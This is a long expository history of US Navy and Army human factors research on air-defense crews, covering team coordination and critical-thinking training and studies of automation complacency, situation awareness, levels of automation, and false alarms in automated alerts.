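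## The 1990s: Training command teams to work under stress

Crews can train on the consoles they already have, whereas new displays require new equipment. While the San Diego laboratory designed its prototype, the Orlando laboratory and its contractors studied training, mostly on the same simulator.

### Sending information before anyone asks

Entin, Serfaty and colleagues at the research company Alphatech began with the idea that good teams change how they coordinate as pressure rises. In quiet periods, members can ask each other for what they need (explicit coordination). Under pressure, questions and answers take time and crowd the voice circuit, so good teams shift to implicit coordination, in which members send colleagues what they will need before they ask. This requires a shared mental model, meaning a similar understanding of the situation and of each other's jobs.

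Alphatech tested whether teams could learn to make this shift. The participants were 59 officers and one civilian, half from the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island, and half from the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California (Sperry, 1995, *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*). They formed 12 teams, each with a TAO and four subordinates. Every team completed two Persian Gulf scenarios before training and two afterward. Each pair included a low-stress scenario and a high-stress one with many more aircraft and ships to identify.

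Four control teams received no coordination training. Four others learned to recognize signs of stress and to adapt, for example by helping an overloaded colleague. They watched acted examples of good and bad teamwork, then practiced in two extra scenarios. The last four teams had the same training, but the experimenters also prompted their TAO to give a situation report every three minutes. After each report, the other team members needed to speak up mainly when their information differed from it.

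Two current or retired naval officers at each site rated the teams from 1 to 7. Green, a naval officer who had taken part in the experiment at Monterey, analyzed the ratings in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (1994).

| Training | Performance before | Performance after | Teamwork before | Teamwork after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 3.58 | 3.40 | 3.53 |
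| Coordination training | 3.56 | 4.28 | 3.54 | 4.26 |
| Coordination training and situation reports | 4.69 | 5.52 | 4.56 | 5.42 |

The control teams barely changed, so repeating the test scenarios does not explain the trained teams' gains of 0.7 to 0.9 points. Extra practice may explain part of the gains, since the control teams apparently did not get the two additional scenarios. The differences between groups were statistically significant (p = 0.011 for performance and 0.008 for teamwork), but the calculation treated each team's low-stress and high-stress scores as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

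The experiment gives little evidence that the situation reports helped. Teams that used them had scored more than a point higher than the others before training, and they improved only slightly more. The two sites used different raters, and the training seemed to have a larger effect at Newport than at Monterey.

It is also unclear whether the training helped most under stress. Entin and Serfaty reported that it did, but Green found no significant effect of stress level on the overall ratings. Sperry found a significant effect on a narrower measure by comparing the four best-performing teams with the three worst after training. In the high-stress scenarios, the coordination rating fell from 6.2 to 5.7 for the best teams and from 3.5 to 2.0 for the worst.

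### Counting what people send and what they ask for

To find out whether the teams communicated differently, two psychologists listened to the scenarios and coded every message by its direction, type and content. They had practiced for about 16 hours on recordings of helicopter pilots, until they agreed on 85% of messages. From these counts the researchers calculated an anticipation ratio:

anticipation ratio = unrequested messages sent to a person ÷ requests that person makes

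If a TAO receives 12 unrequested messages and makes 6 requests, the ratio of unrequested messages to requests is 2. A ratio above 1 suggests that colleagues are anticipating what the recipient needs. Butchibabu (2016) describes another version, which divides all communications by requests. If that total includes the requests themselves, this version can never fall below 1, so ratios from different studies may not be comparable.

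Entin and Serfaty reported that trained teams shifted strongly toward anticipating their teammates' need for information. According to Butchibabu, they also found that teams that coordinated more implicitly made fewer errors under heavy workload. But the anticipation ratio does not measure whether messages are correct. Aboard the Vincennes, the tactical information coordinator kept wrongly reporting that the airliner was descending, and any of those reports that nobody had asked for would have raised the ratio.

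Situation reports can spread a mistake in the same way. Sperry describes an earlier Alphatech experiment in which hearing the leader's current assessment reduced explicit coordination but increased errors. Green recommended teaching subordinates to speak up when they disagree with the TAO, who may lack critical information.

### Imagining that the assessment is wrong

A well-informed officer still has to decide what the evidence means. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes training for situations that do not fit a familiar pattern. The training was based on interviews about nine real incidents in which officers had to decide whether to engage an aircraft or ship of unknown intent.

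The training has four steps. Officers first build a story around their assessment, including what should already have happened and what should happen next if the assessment is true. They then test the story against the evidence and try to explain anything that conflicts with it. Next, they evaluate how many doubtful assumptions the story now needs and consider another story if there are too many. Meanwhile, they plan for the possibility that they are wrong.

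To find hidden assumptions, officers imagine that an infallible crystal ball has shown their conclusion to be false, even though every observation supporting it is correct. They have to explain how this could be, and the instructor then rules out that explanation and asks for another.

One officer had reasoned much like this in a real incident. An aircraft was approaching an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran, flying low and not answering IFF challenges. Only its slow speed did not fit an attack. The anti-air warfare coordinator assumed it was hostile anyway and looked for a reason for its slow speed. The pilot might be searching for the ship by eye, but the aircraft was flying straight rather than in a search pattern. The pilot might be searching by radar, but the ship detected no radar signals. The only explanation left was that the pilot planned to fire blind, which seemed implausible.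 The coordinator held fire and aimed the ship's fire-control radar at the aircraft as a warning. The pilot immediately switched on the transponder, which gave a friendly reply.

Officers also learned when to skip this process. They should normally act at once unless they can safely wait, a mistake would have serious consequences, and something about the situation is unusual. Less experienced officers tended to think they had run out of time as soon as their ship was within the stated range of the other side's weapons. More experienced officers also considered the ranges at which the other side had fired in the past.

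### Did officers judge better?

Cohen and colleagues tested the training twice. At Newport, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training, while 20 controls heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed problems in their jobs. The tests before and after these sessions took place on the same day. At Monterey, 35 officers attended five two-hour sessions over two weeks, and two of those sessions were for training. The Monterey test had no control group. Only about half the officers there were from the Navy, and just 14% had served as a TAO.

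In both experiments, the researchers paused each test scenario three times and asked officers to assess a track, list evidence against an assessment, suggest alternatives and say what they would do. The first three rows show averages per pause.

| Measure | Newport, controls | Newport, trained | Monterey, before | Monterey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence found | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
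| Explanations for that evidence | 0.40 | 0.68 | 2.57 | 3.25 |
| Alternative assessments suggested | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Officers agreeing with the expert, in one of two scenarios | 43% | 77% | 60% | 81% |

The results are strongest for finding conflicting evidence, which improved significantly in both experiments. At Newport, the differences in explanations and alternatives could have been due to chance. Trained officers there were about twice as likely as controls to decide in advance what would make them engage a track (13% versus 6%).

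The evidence for better judgment is weaker. Agreement with the expert improved in only one of the two scenarios in each experiment, and the expert was the retired officer who had designed the scenarios. In the Newport scenario that showed an effect, the approaching track might have been taking part in a rescue or using it as cover for an attack. Controls were more likely to call the track hostile, while trained officers tended to offer help with the rescue, as the expert did. The training may have made officers better at telling hostile tracks from harmless ones, or just more reluctant to call any track hostile. Reluctance alone would raise agreement whenever the expert thought a track was harmless.

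The pauses also made the test easier than a real engagement. Officers had time to write down their reasoning, and they could not maneuver the ship, challenge an aircraft or fire.

Later research answered some of these doubts. *The effects of critical thinking instruction on training complex decision making* reports two studies in which all participants did the same exercises, but only half were taught critical thinking. The instruction improved decisions in both studies. In the second, which used a more realistic simulator, it helped specifically with problems that participants had not trained on. These studies are better evidence that the instruction helps beyond the effect of practice.

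*Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, reports an Army experiment that found no loss of confidence after training. The Navy officers' confidence did not fall either. These results are some evidence against the worry that officers who learn to doubt themselves will hesitate.

### Learning from mistakes and coping with stress

RAND's air-defense crews of the 1950s improved with practice and knowledge of their results. The Navy's guided team self-correction added a procedure for discussing those results. Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* describes a version that starts with half an hour of instruction on teamwork. The team then runs a scenario while observers write down good and poor examples of how members exchange information, communicate, support each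 other and take the initiative.

Afterward, an instructor reviews the main events with the team, then the examples of teamwork, and the members work out what to improve. Before the second scenario, the student playing the commanding officer turns these points into goals. That student also leads the next discussion. This time the team gets a blank form and has to recall its own examples.

The team can replay difficult moments on the prototype display. In one case, the rules require the team to check that an aircraft has left its own country's airspace before warning it, but by then the pilot may already be close enough to fire. The team can stop the replay there and agree on what to do next time.

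Pooled results from experiments on team training in general show a small to moderate improvement in performance. Self-correction is also practical for a warship's crew because members can continue it without an outside instructor.

In stress exposure training, people first learn how stress affects performance, then practice ways to control their own reactions, and finally use these skills in scenarios that gradually become more stressful. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris give a sample lesson in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, about a supervisor whose ship has lost its data link. In the first version, the supervisor shouts at the watch team, and everyone becomes upset while waiting for direction. In the second, the supervisor relaxes tense neck muscles, thinks "I can handle this", and asks the team what happened. The supervisor learns that the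 link's radio frequency had changed and starts to restore the connection.

McCarthy and colleagues write that the Navy's research showed sailors could maintain their performance under stress by combining such skills with team coordination and critical thinking. They do not say how large the benefit was or how much of it came from stress training alone.

### Combining training with the new display

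Teaching all of the program's methods would have taken about 12½ hours. For a final experiment, Johnston and colleagues cut the training to about 5½ hours on decision making and teamwork. Only the commanding officer and the TAO used the prototype display. The researchers planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both the training and the display with eight that had neither, using four 30-minute scenarios. The participants were experienced officers studying at Newport.

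This design could show whether the training and display worked together, but not how much each contributed. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, but mainly to help the researchers refine the procedure. By June 1999, only four teams in each main group had finished, and Johnston and colleagues published their plans before they had results.

They also reported difficulty getting raters to agree on how well teams performed. To fix this, they wrote clearer scoring rules and had raters score what a team planned separately from what it did. The same problem affects the earlier evidence for coordination training, much of which comes from observers' ratings.

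### From the school to the ship

By the late 1990s, the Navy had smaller budgets and crews and wanted to do more of its training aboard ship. McCarthy and colleagues were turning the classroom lessons into a self-paced computer course so instructors could concentrate on team exercises. A separate program had adapted the half-hour teamwork course to train shipboard instructors. These were practical steps toward use at sea, but they do not show how many crews adopted the methods or whether those crews made fewer mistakes.

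The main experiments also do not show how long the benefits last. The coordination teams took their final tests immediately after training, and the critical-thinking officers took theirs the same day or within a two-week course. All the participants were students in teams or classes put together for the research. A ship's crew may do better because its members already know each other, but it loses trained people when they move to new posts.

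The Navy also used the program's scoring methods and parts of its display in a project that compared full air-defense teams with smaller ones using a new console. A smaller team might struggle to apply some of the training, because fewer people would be free to help an overloaded colleague.

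## 1983 to 2000: What automation does to monitoring and situation awareness

The Navy designed its new displays and training for officers who worked out for themselves what an aircraft was doing. When software does more of that work, the people watching it may understand the situation less well and get less practice at handling it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial process plants, with other examples from aircraft cockpits.

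Even designers who see people as unreliable leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skills that a monitor rarely uses. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant also fades without use. A monitor also lacks a current sense of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but a Patriot officer who has to overrule the software may have less than a minute.

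Monitoring is also difficult because an organization installs a computer to make certain decisions better than a person can, then asks a person to check them. The person cannot repeat the calculations in time and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. In the imagined case of Track 214, a friendly fighter with a broken transponder, an officer cannot recalculate the identity score every few seconds but can judge whether "hostile" is a sensible label. To do that, the officer has to know how the software scores tracks and where friendly aircraft are likely to be.

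Bainbridge cited Mackworth's clock experiments and concluded that people cannot effectively watch for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour. Her conclusion goes further than the evidence, since participants in Adams's simulated air-defense task missed very few changes even over three hours. Her argument about lost skill and knowledge does not depend on the half-hour limit.

### Bainbridge's remedies

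Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them regular simulator practice. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies rather than set responses. The most reliable systems may need the most training, since their operators get the least practice on the job. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants depended on people who had once run them by hand, experience that later operators would lack.

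Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too large to correct. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilot did not know about the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it just above the Pacific.

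Some failures develop within seconds, too fast for a person to diagnose. Bainbridge wrote that these need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. This standard is hard for air defense to meet, because an automatic launch at a friendly aircraft can also happen within seconds, and the crew's chance to stop it is often the main safeguard.

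The paper was an argument and reported no new experiment, but its main claims have lasted well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

### Measuring situation awareness

To test such claims, researchers needed to measure what a person monitoring a system knows. Mica Endsley, an engineer who had worked on fighter aircraft, defined three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

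For Track 214, an officer at the first level knows that the aircraft has given no IFF reply and is outside its corridor, but could still fail to connect these facts. At the second level, the officer understands that the aircraft could be a damaged friendly fighter. At the third, the officer expects it to reach the airfield in 100 seconds and sees that the software may launch before then.

Endsley measures situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks questions such as "Which aircraft are descending?" or "Which will come within weapons range first?" The experimenter then scores the answers against the computer's record of the true situation. Because the timing is random, participants cannot easily prepare for a freeze.

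This is more objective than asking people how aware they feel, but it depends on memory. An officer who has forgotten an aircraft's altitude but knows where to find it will score badly on that question. The method works best for information that people must keep in mind to understand a situation. It is less useful for facts they can look up in a second, and it can't show whether they would have looked them up.

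### Missed failures under reliable automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments, with 40 participants in all, that tested whether people stop checking automation that seems to work. Complacency here means checking an automated system too little because one assumes it is working properly.

In the first, each participant used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving target centered by hand and managed the fuel. An automated routine monitored a set of gauges and corrected malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any it missed.

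The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in every 10 minutes. The automation consistently caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some participants and 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two rates every 10 minutes. Participants whose automation varied in reliability detected 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for those whose automation was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

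People whose automation consistently missed 7 of 16 malfunctions did about as badly as those whose automation missed only 2, so high reliability alone does not explain this result. Changes in reliability may have reminded people to keep checking. In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor, and they detected malfunctions very well under every condition. The misses therefore seem to have come from dividing attention between tasks rather than from watching for half an hour. Air-defense officers often have to divide their attention too, as the captain of the Vincennes did during the gunfight.

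Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several tasks cannot watch everything, and should look less often at whatever a machine handles well. They would call operators complacent only if they checked less often than an ideal operator would. The 1993 experiment recorded what people detected but not where they looked, so it did not measure how often they checked. The objection is a good one, but it fits the less reliable automation poorly. That routine missed almost half the malfunctions, and it is hard to see why an ideal operator would mostly ignore it unless the other tasks mattered much more.

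Malfunctions are also far rarer in most working systems than they were in this experiment. In later experiments, the automation had more realistic reliability and failed only once. Monitoring was severely impaired and became worse as people gained experience with the system.

One proposed remedy is adaptive automation, which changes the division of work between person and machine during a task. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants back manual control of the gauges for 10 minutes, and the participants caught more automation failures afterward. The group did some of its work for the Navy, including Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues' *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, but that work concerned pilots in advanced cockpits. The remedy is also difficult to use in combat, because a crew facing several ballistic missiles cannot take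 back manual control just to stay alert.

### Awareness and recovery at different levels

Even a monitor who detects a failure may have lost the awareness and skill to take over the task by hand, a problem called out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity. Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it in 1995 with a navigation task. People chose routes for a car with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice.

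The experiment compared five ways of choosing a route. In one, participants chose without help. In the other four, the system suggested a route, acted on its choice if the participant agreed, acted unless the participant vetoed it, or did everything itself. The system then failed, and participants had to choose alone.

After the automation failed, people who had worked with it took longer to decide than those who had made their own decisions, and the delay was greatest after full automation. The slower decisions coincided with lower situation awareness. Participants under full automation still took in the basic facts but understood them less well. This loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on a problem to passively following the automation's solution.

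This supports Bainbridge's point that a monitor needs time to understand a situation before taking over. But the main harm was slower decisions in an unhurried task. The experiment does not show how many more wrong decisions an air-defense crew would make, although a delay of a few seconds matters more when the crew has at most 30 seconds to override the system.

In a 2000 presentation, Endsley also blamed lost awareness on poor understanding of complex systems, changes in workload and changes in displays. One example was the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute because the aircraft was in a different mode than they thought. Involving operators more actively might not prevent such an error if the display does not make the mode clear.

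Kaber and Endsley tested a finer scale. They divided control into four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. They assigned each function to the person, the computer or both, which gave ten levels of automation that differ from Sheridan and Verplank's ten.

Thirty students each completed four 10-minute trials in which they tried to eliminate colored boxes moving toward the center of a screen. They could not eliminate them all, so they had to plan. In two of the trials, the automation handed over full manual control three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times to ask SAGAT questions.

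In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. They did worse when both they and the computer generated options, perhaps because considering the computer's suggestions added work. But they recovered less well from a failure when the computer had been carrying out the actions for them.

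But automating the selection of options reduced people's workload and improved their awareness, even though it moved them further from the decision. They may have had more time to look at the whole screen because they no longer had to choose each box. The task looks a little like an air-defense scope, but every box was a legitimate target, so the students could not make the equivalent of a friendly-fire error.

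### Four stages, each with its own level

By 2000, the evidence suggested that the effects of automation depended on which part of a task the computer did. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens built this into their model, which rates automation separately at four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and acting on it.

The table applies the model to Patriot in automatic mode, with identification also on automatic, and to Aegis when the crew fires only on human orders, as aboard the Vincennes. The ratings are rough judgments based on how the systems work and do not come from the 2000 paper.

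| Stage | Patriot, automatic mode | Aegis, firing on human orders |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | High: the radar searches and opens tracks by itself | Mixed: the radar tracks aircraft, but people send radio queries and request IFF replies |
| Analyze it | High: software classifies and identifies the track and calculates the time left | Low to medium: the computer shows speed and altitude, and the team works out identity and intent |
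| Select a decision | High: software ranks eligible targets and chooses one | Low: the captain or TAO decides, usually from planned responses |
| Act | High: software launches unless someone stops it | Medium: a person fires on order, and the ship's systems guide the missile |

The second row helps show where each crew should look for mistakes. The Vincennes's computers had the correct altitude, and people made the error while interpreting the data. In Patriot's automatic mode, the software does most of the interpreting, so the crew has to find errors in the software's conclusions. Adding another person to approve the launch would not necessarily help with either problem.

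Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also proposed a method for choosing the level of automation. The designer first considers how a given level would affect workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, then how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. The designer then adjusts the level and checks again. As Hawley and colleagues explain in their Army primer, this method can justify keeping a person actively involved even if full automation would in theory perform better.

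Under the model, high automation suits the first two stages when the information is reliable, but selecting decisions calls for more caution when errors would be serious. The exception is when a person would not have time to respond, as may be the case in defense against ballistic missiles. This leaves open what the crew should do during such an engagement, because a person with too little time to decide may also have too little time to veto.

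### When the aid is wrong

If decision automation is riskier than information automation, wrong advice should do more harm than wrong information. William Crocoll and Bruce Coury tested this in 1990 with a simulated air-defense task in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. An aid gave one group information about an aircraft's status, another group a recommended action, and a third group both.

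When the aid was wrong, performance suffered least among people who had received only status information. They still had to make the decision themselves, which may have led them to compare the aid with other evidence, a step that a recommendation lets people skip.

In a study published in 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in a simulated Army command task. Participants paired enemy targets with friendly units that could fire on them. One aid organized the relevant information. Three others recommended decisions, with output ranging from a full list of options to a single best choice. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time.

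Correct aids helped people decide faster. When an aid was wrong, accuracy dropped more if it gave recommendations than if it organized information, especially when the aid was usually right. Hawley and colleagues called it one of the true ironies of automation that a more reliable aid does more damage when it fails. A more reliable aid can still reduce the total number of errors. If people accept every recommendation, an aid that is right 80% of the time leads to 20 errors in 100 decisions, compared with 40 for one that is right 60% of the time.

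These two experiments are the most direct evidence for treating the stages differently in weapons control. They support showing a crew why a track looks hostile before recommending an attack. But "status" is a broad category that also includes the "F-14" label aboard the Vincennes. A false identity may do nearly as much harm as a false recommendation when rules already determine the response to a hostile track.

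### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments to look for a general trade-off between the benefits and harms of automation. They combined the stage and level of automation into a single "degree of automation", which rises when the computer does more within a stage or takes on a later one. As the degree rose, people generally performed better in routine work and had less workload, but their situation awareness fell and they performed worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when automation moved from analyzing information to choosing what to do.

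Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the pattern would hold outside simplified laboratory tasks. In a 2020 study, they tested licensed operators on a realistic nuclear power plant simulator with different degrees of automation and did not find the predicted trade-off.

Professional operators know their plant, work in teams, and have procedures and alarms to help them notice a failure, while many laboratory participants have none of these advantages. But studies with licensed crews are usually small because few crews are available, so they can easily miss a moderate effect. The nuclear results are good evidence that the trade-off is not a law, but they do not show that it is absent from professional work in general.

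Air-defense crews resemble the nuclear operators in training and teamwork, but they often have less time, and an enemy may be trying to deceive them. A wrong identity label also gives no obvious sign of failure, unlike a pump that stops. The safest course for a designer is probably to assume that the trade-off could occur and test for it by giving trained crews failures they do not expect.

### The case against levels

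A separate dispute concerns whether numbered levels help designers at all. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using them to guide the design of autonomous systems. It argued that the levels focus attention on the computer when designers should consider how people and computers work together. The levels also encourage people to give a whole system one number, although the division of work differs between functions and changes during a mission.

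The task force proposed asking which decisions to delegate to the computer, at what point in the mission and under which commander. For Patriot, asking these questions would cover the work of the battalion staff who enter safe-passage corridors hours before the battle, whereas assigning a level of automation to the launch decision would not.

Defenders of levels of automation accept that a single number for a whole system is misleading. Endsley replied to the critics in a 2018 paper, "Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design". Designers still have to decide how much of each function to automate, and the experiments show that this choice affects performance. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley treats the level as one of several choices, along with which functions to automate and when to change the level during a task.

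The two sides are closer than they seem, because the four-stage model already did not use a single number for the level of automation. The task force's criticism applies best to a contract or policy that only demands "level 6". But the task force's own questions do not predict what will happen to a crew's awareness if the computer takes over a decision. Designers still need experiments that compare different degrees of automation to predict that.

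### How much of this came from air defense

Air defense made mostly peripheral contributions to the theory, whose claims about lost skill came from industrial plants and cockpits. Bainbridge's evidence on monitoring came from Mackworth's research, which grew out of wartime radar watches. Bainbridge also quoted Sinaiko, who had helped run the Navy's Cornfield air-defense experiments. Sinaiko observed that people let the computer assign tasks when the load was light but overrode it much more often when it was heavy. This suggests that operators may intervene most when they have the least time to do it well.

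The three levels of situation awareness draw more on fighter pilots than on ground or ship crews. The complacency experiments used a flight simulation, and Endsley and Kiris used car navigation. The 2000 paper mentioned the Army's THAAD missile defense system as an example of high automation in the first three stages and low automation in the last, but presented no data on THAAD crews. Crocoll and Coury's comparison of status and recommendation aids, however, did test people on an air-defense task.

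Hawley and colleagues then drew on the work of Bainbridge and Endsley and the four-stage model to explain, for the Army, the demands on Patriot operators. They described switching between semiautomatic and automatic modes as a limited form of adaptive automation, since the operator can hand work to the computer and take it back.

Drzymala and colleagues later asked 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators which of eight problems from the research literature would most harm a mission. On a scale where 8 was the worst, an incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9. Failing to combine critical information and maintain situation awareness averaged 5.6. Automation bias, which the researchers defined as accepting the system's recommendations without critical thought, averaged 3.0.

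The soldiers' answers fit Bainbridge's view that a monitor needs deep knowledge of the system. The low score for automation bias is harder to interpret, because people who rely too much on a system may not realize it. Warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists in air defense, worried about this bias more than the other soldiers did. The groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison, but the researchers suggested that soldiers who know the system better may be more aware of this danger.

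## From 1997: False alarms, missed alarms and trust in automated alerts

How readily a crew should accept an automated label depends on how often such labels are right. In air defense, an "enemy missile" label can be rarely right even when the software almost never makes a mistake, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose the software sounds an alert whenever it labels an object a ballistic missile. Let p be the share of all objects that really are missiles, h the share of missiles that the software flags, and f the share of other objects that it flags by mistake. The probability that a given object is a missile and sets off an alert is h × p. The probability that it is something else and sets off an alert is f × (1 − p). The chance that an alert is true is therefore

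P(missile | alert) = (h × p) ÷ (h × p + f × (1 − p)).

This formula is Bayes' rule. The 2003 war in Iraq shows how much p matters. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending and about 41,000 sorties (individual flights) by coalition aircraft. If the software flags all nine missiles, the formula becomes 9 ÷ (9 + 41,000 × f). The error rates in the table are assumptions for illustration, not measurements of Patriot.

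| Friendly sorties labeled as missiles | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Share of all objects labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 69% | 99.99% |
| 1 per 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% | 99.9% |
| 1 per 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% | 99% |

In the second row, the software classifies 99.9% of objects correctly, but 82% of its alerts are false. The absence of an alert is far more reliable than an alert. Even if the software missed three of the nine missiles, fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged objects would be missiles.

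The calculation counts each sortie once, although several batteries may track the same aircraft. The Board estimated that the 60 Patriot units in the war could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If every unit had observed every sortie once, one false label per million observations would still have produced two or three false alerts.

A stricter criterion would mean fewer false alerts but more missed missiles, so designers may reasonably accept many false alerts if a missile could carry a chemical warhead. The crew then needs to know that an alert is weak evidence by itself but still a reason to look closely.

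### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In an influential 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automation, including use, misuse and disuse. Use means choosing to switch it on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, for example by letting a false "missile" label stand. Disuse means neglecting automation that could help, as when an operator on the Stark switched off the missile alarm. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and according to Parasuraman and Riley, they often occur because designers ignored the base rate when they set the alarm's threshold.

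Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without enough thought for the people who will work with them. The operator then gets the leftover duties that Bainbridge described, which can encourage both misuse and disuse. Hawley and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that the supervisory job in air defense was still not well understood, which suggests that the Army had automated the work before deciding what its crews should do.

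Misuse can take two forms. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita explain in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that a person makes an error of omission by failing to act because no alert sounded, and an error of commission by following a wrong alert. Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, drew a similar distinction in papers from 2001 and 2004 between compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance, which is holding back when none does.

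In Meyer's analysis, a crew's compliance with alerts should depend only on how often alerts are true, and its reliance on the system's silence should depend only on how often there is no threat when the system is silent. Given the numbers in the table's second row, a rational crew would rely heavily on silence but check every alert.

### Aids that cry wolf and aids that miss

People do not keep the two responses so separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two tasks of equal priority. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered. They also watched a hard-to-read gauge and pressed a key when its value left a safe range, which happened in half of the 30-second trials.

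One group had no help with the gauge. A second had a perfect aid that spoke an alert whenever the gauge left the range. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One aid never missed a failure but gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of 40 failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to misses | Aid prone to false alarms |
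|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in detecting failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.61 | 2.04 |
| Seconds to respond to a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| Seconds to respond after a true alert | – | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.69 |

Misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Participants whose aid missed events checked the gauge themselves while the aid was silent, which worsened their joystick control, but they answered alerts as fast as participants with the perfect aid. False alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. Participants whose aid gave false alarms were slow to answer true alerts, apparently because they checked the gauge first, and they still wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms. Their joystick control was also worse than that of the perfect-aid group when the aid was silent, although their aid never missed an event.

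Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may lower trust in the aid as a whole. Frequent alerts may also be distracting. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and each group had only about eight people.

Other results are mixed. An earlier experiment by Dixon and Wickens, which used a simulated drone and aids that were 67% reliable, found that false alarms and missed alarms had largely separate effects. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested this again in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, and Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, lists their study among those in which the effects overlapped.

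However, Schuler also describes a 2007 experiment by Wickens and Colcombe in which student pilots watched for air traffic conflicts. They did better with an aid that had four false alarms for every miss than with one that had equal numbers of each. So false alarms do not always make an aid worse, even though they can harm both compliance and reliance.

A crew's response also depends on whether it can check an alert. In four experiments with a simulated chemical plant, Manzey and colleagues found that people ignored many alerts when few of them were true. Far fewer people did so when they could look at the underlying data, even when checking took more effort. But when the researchers made a second task that participants were also doing harder, they began to ignore alerts again. This is worrying for air defense, because a crew has the least time to check alerts during a heavy attack.

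### Is an aid below 70% worse than none?

Researchers often repeat a rule that an aid must be right at least 70% of the time to be worth having. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper, still gives a threshold of 70% to 75%. The rule comes from Wickens and Dixon, who in 2007 compared people's performance with and without imperfect aids across 35 results. They scored each result by whether the aid significantly helped or hurt, and fitted a line that crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

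Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their crossing point was 65%, but the interval was much wider, from 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies found that aids did harm. Both came from the group that ran the gauge and drone experiments, and without them the analysis had no crossing point.

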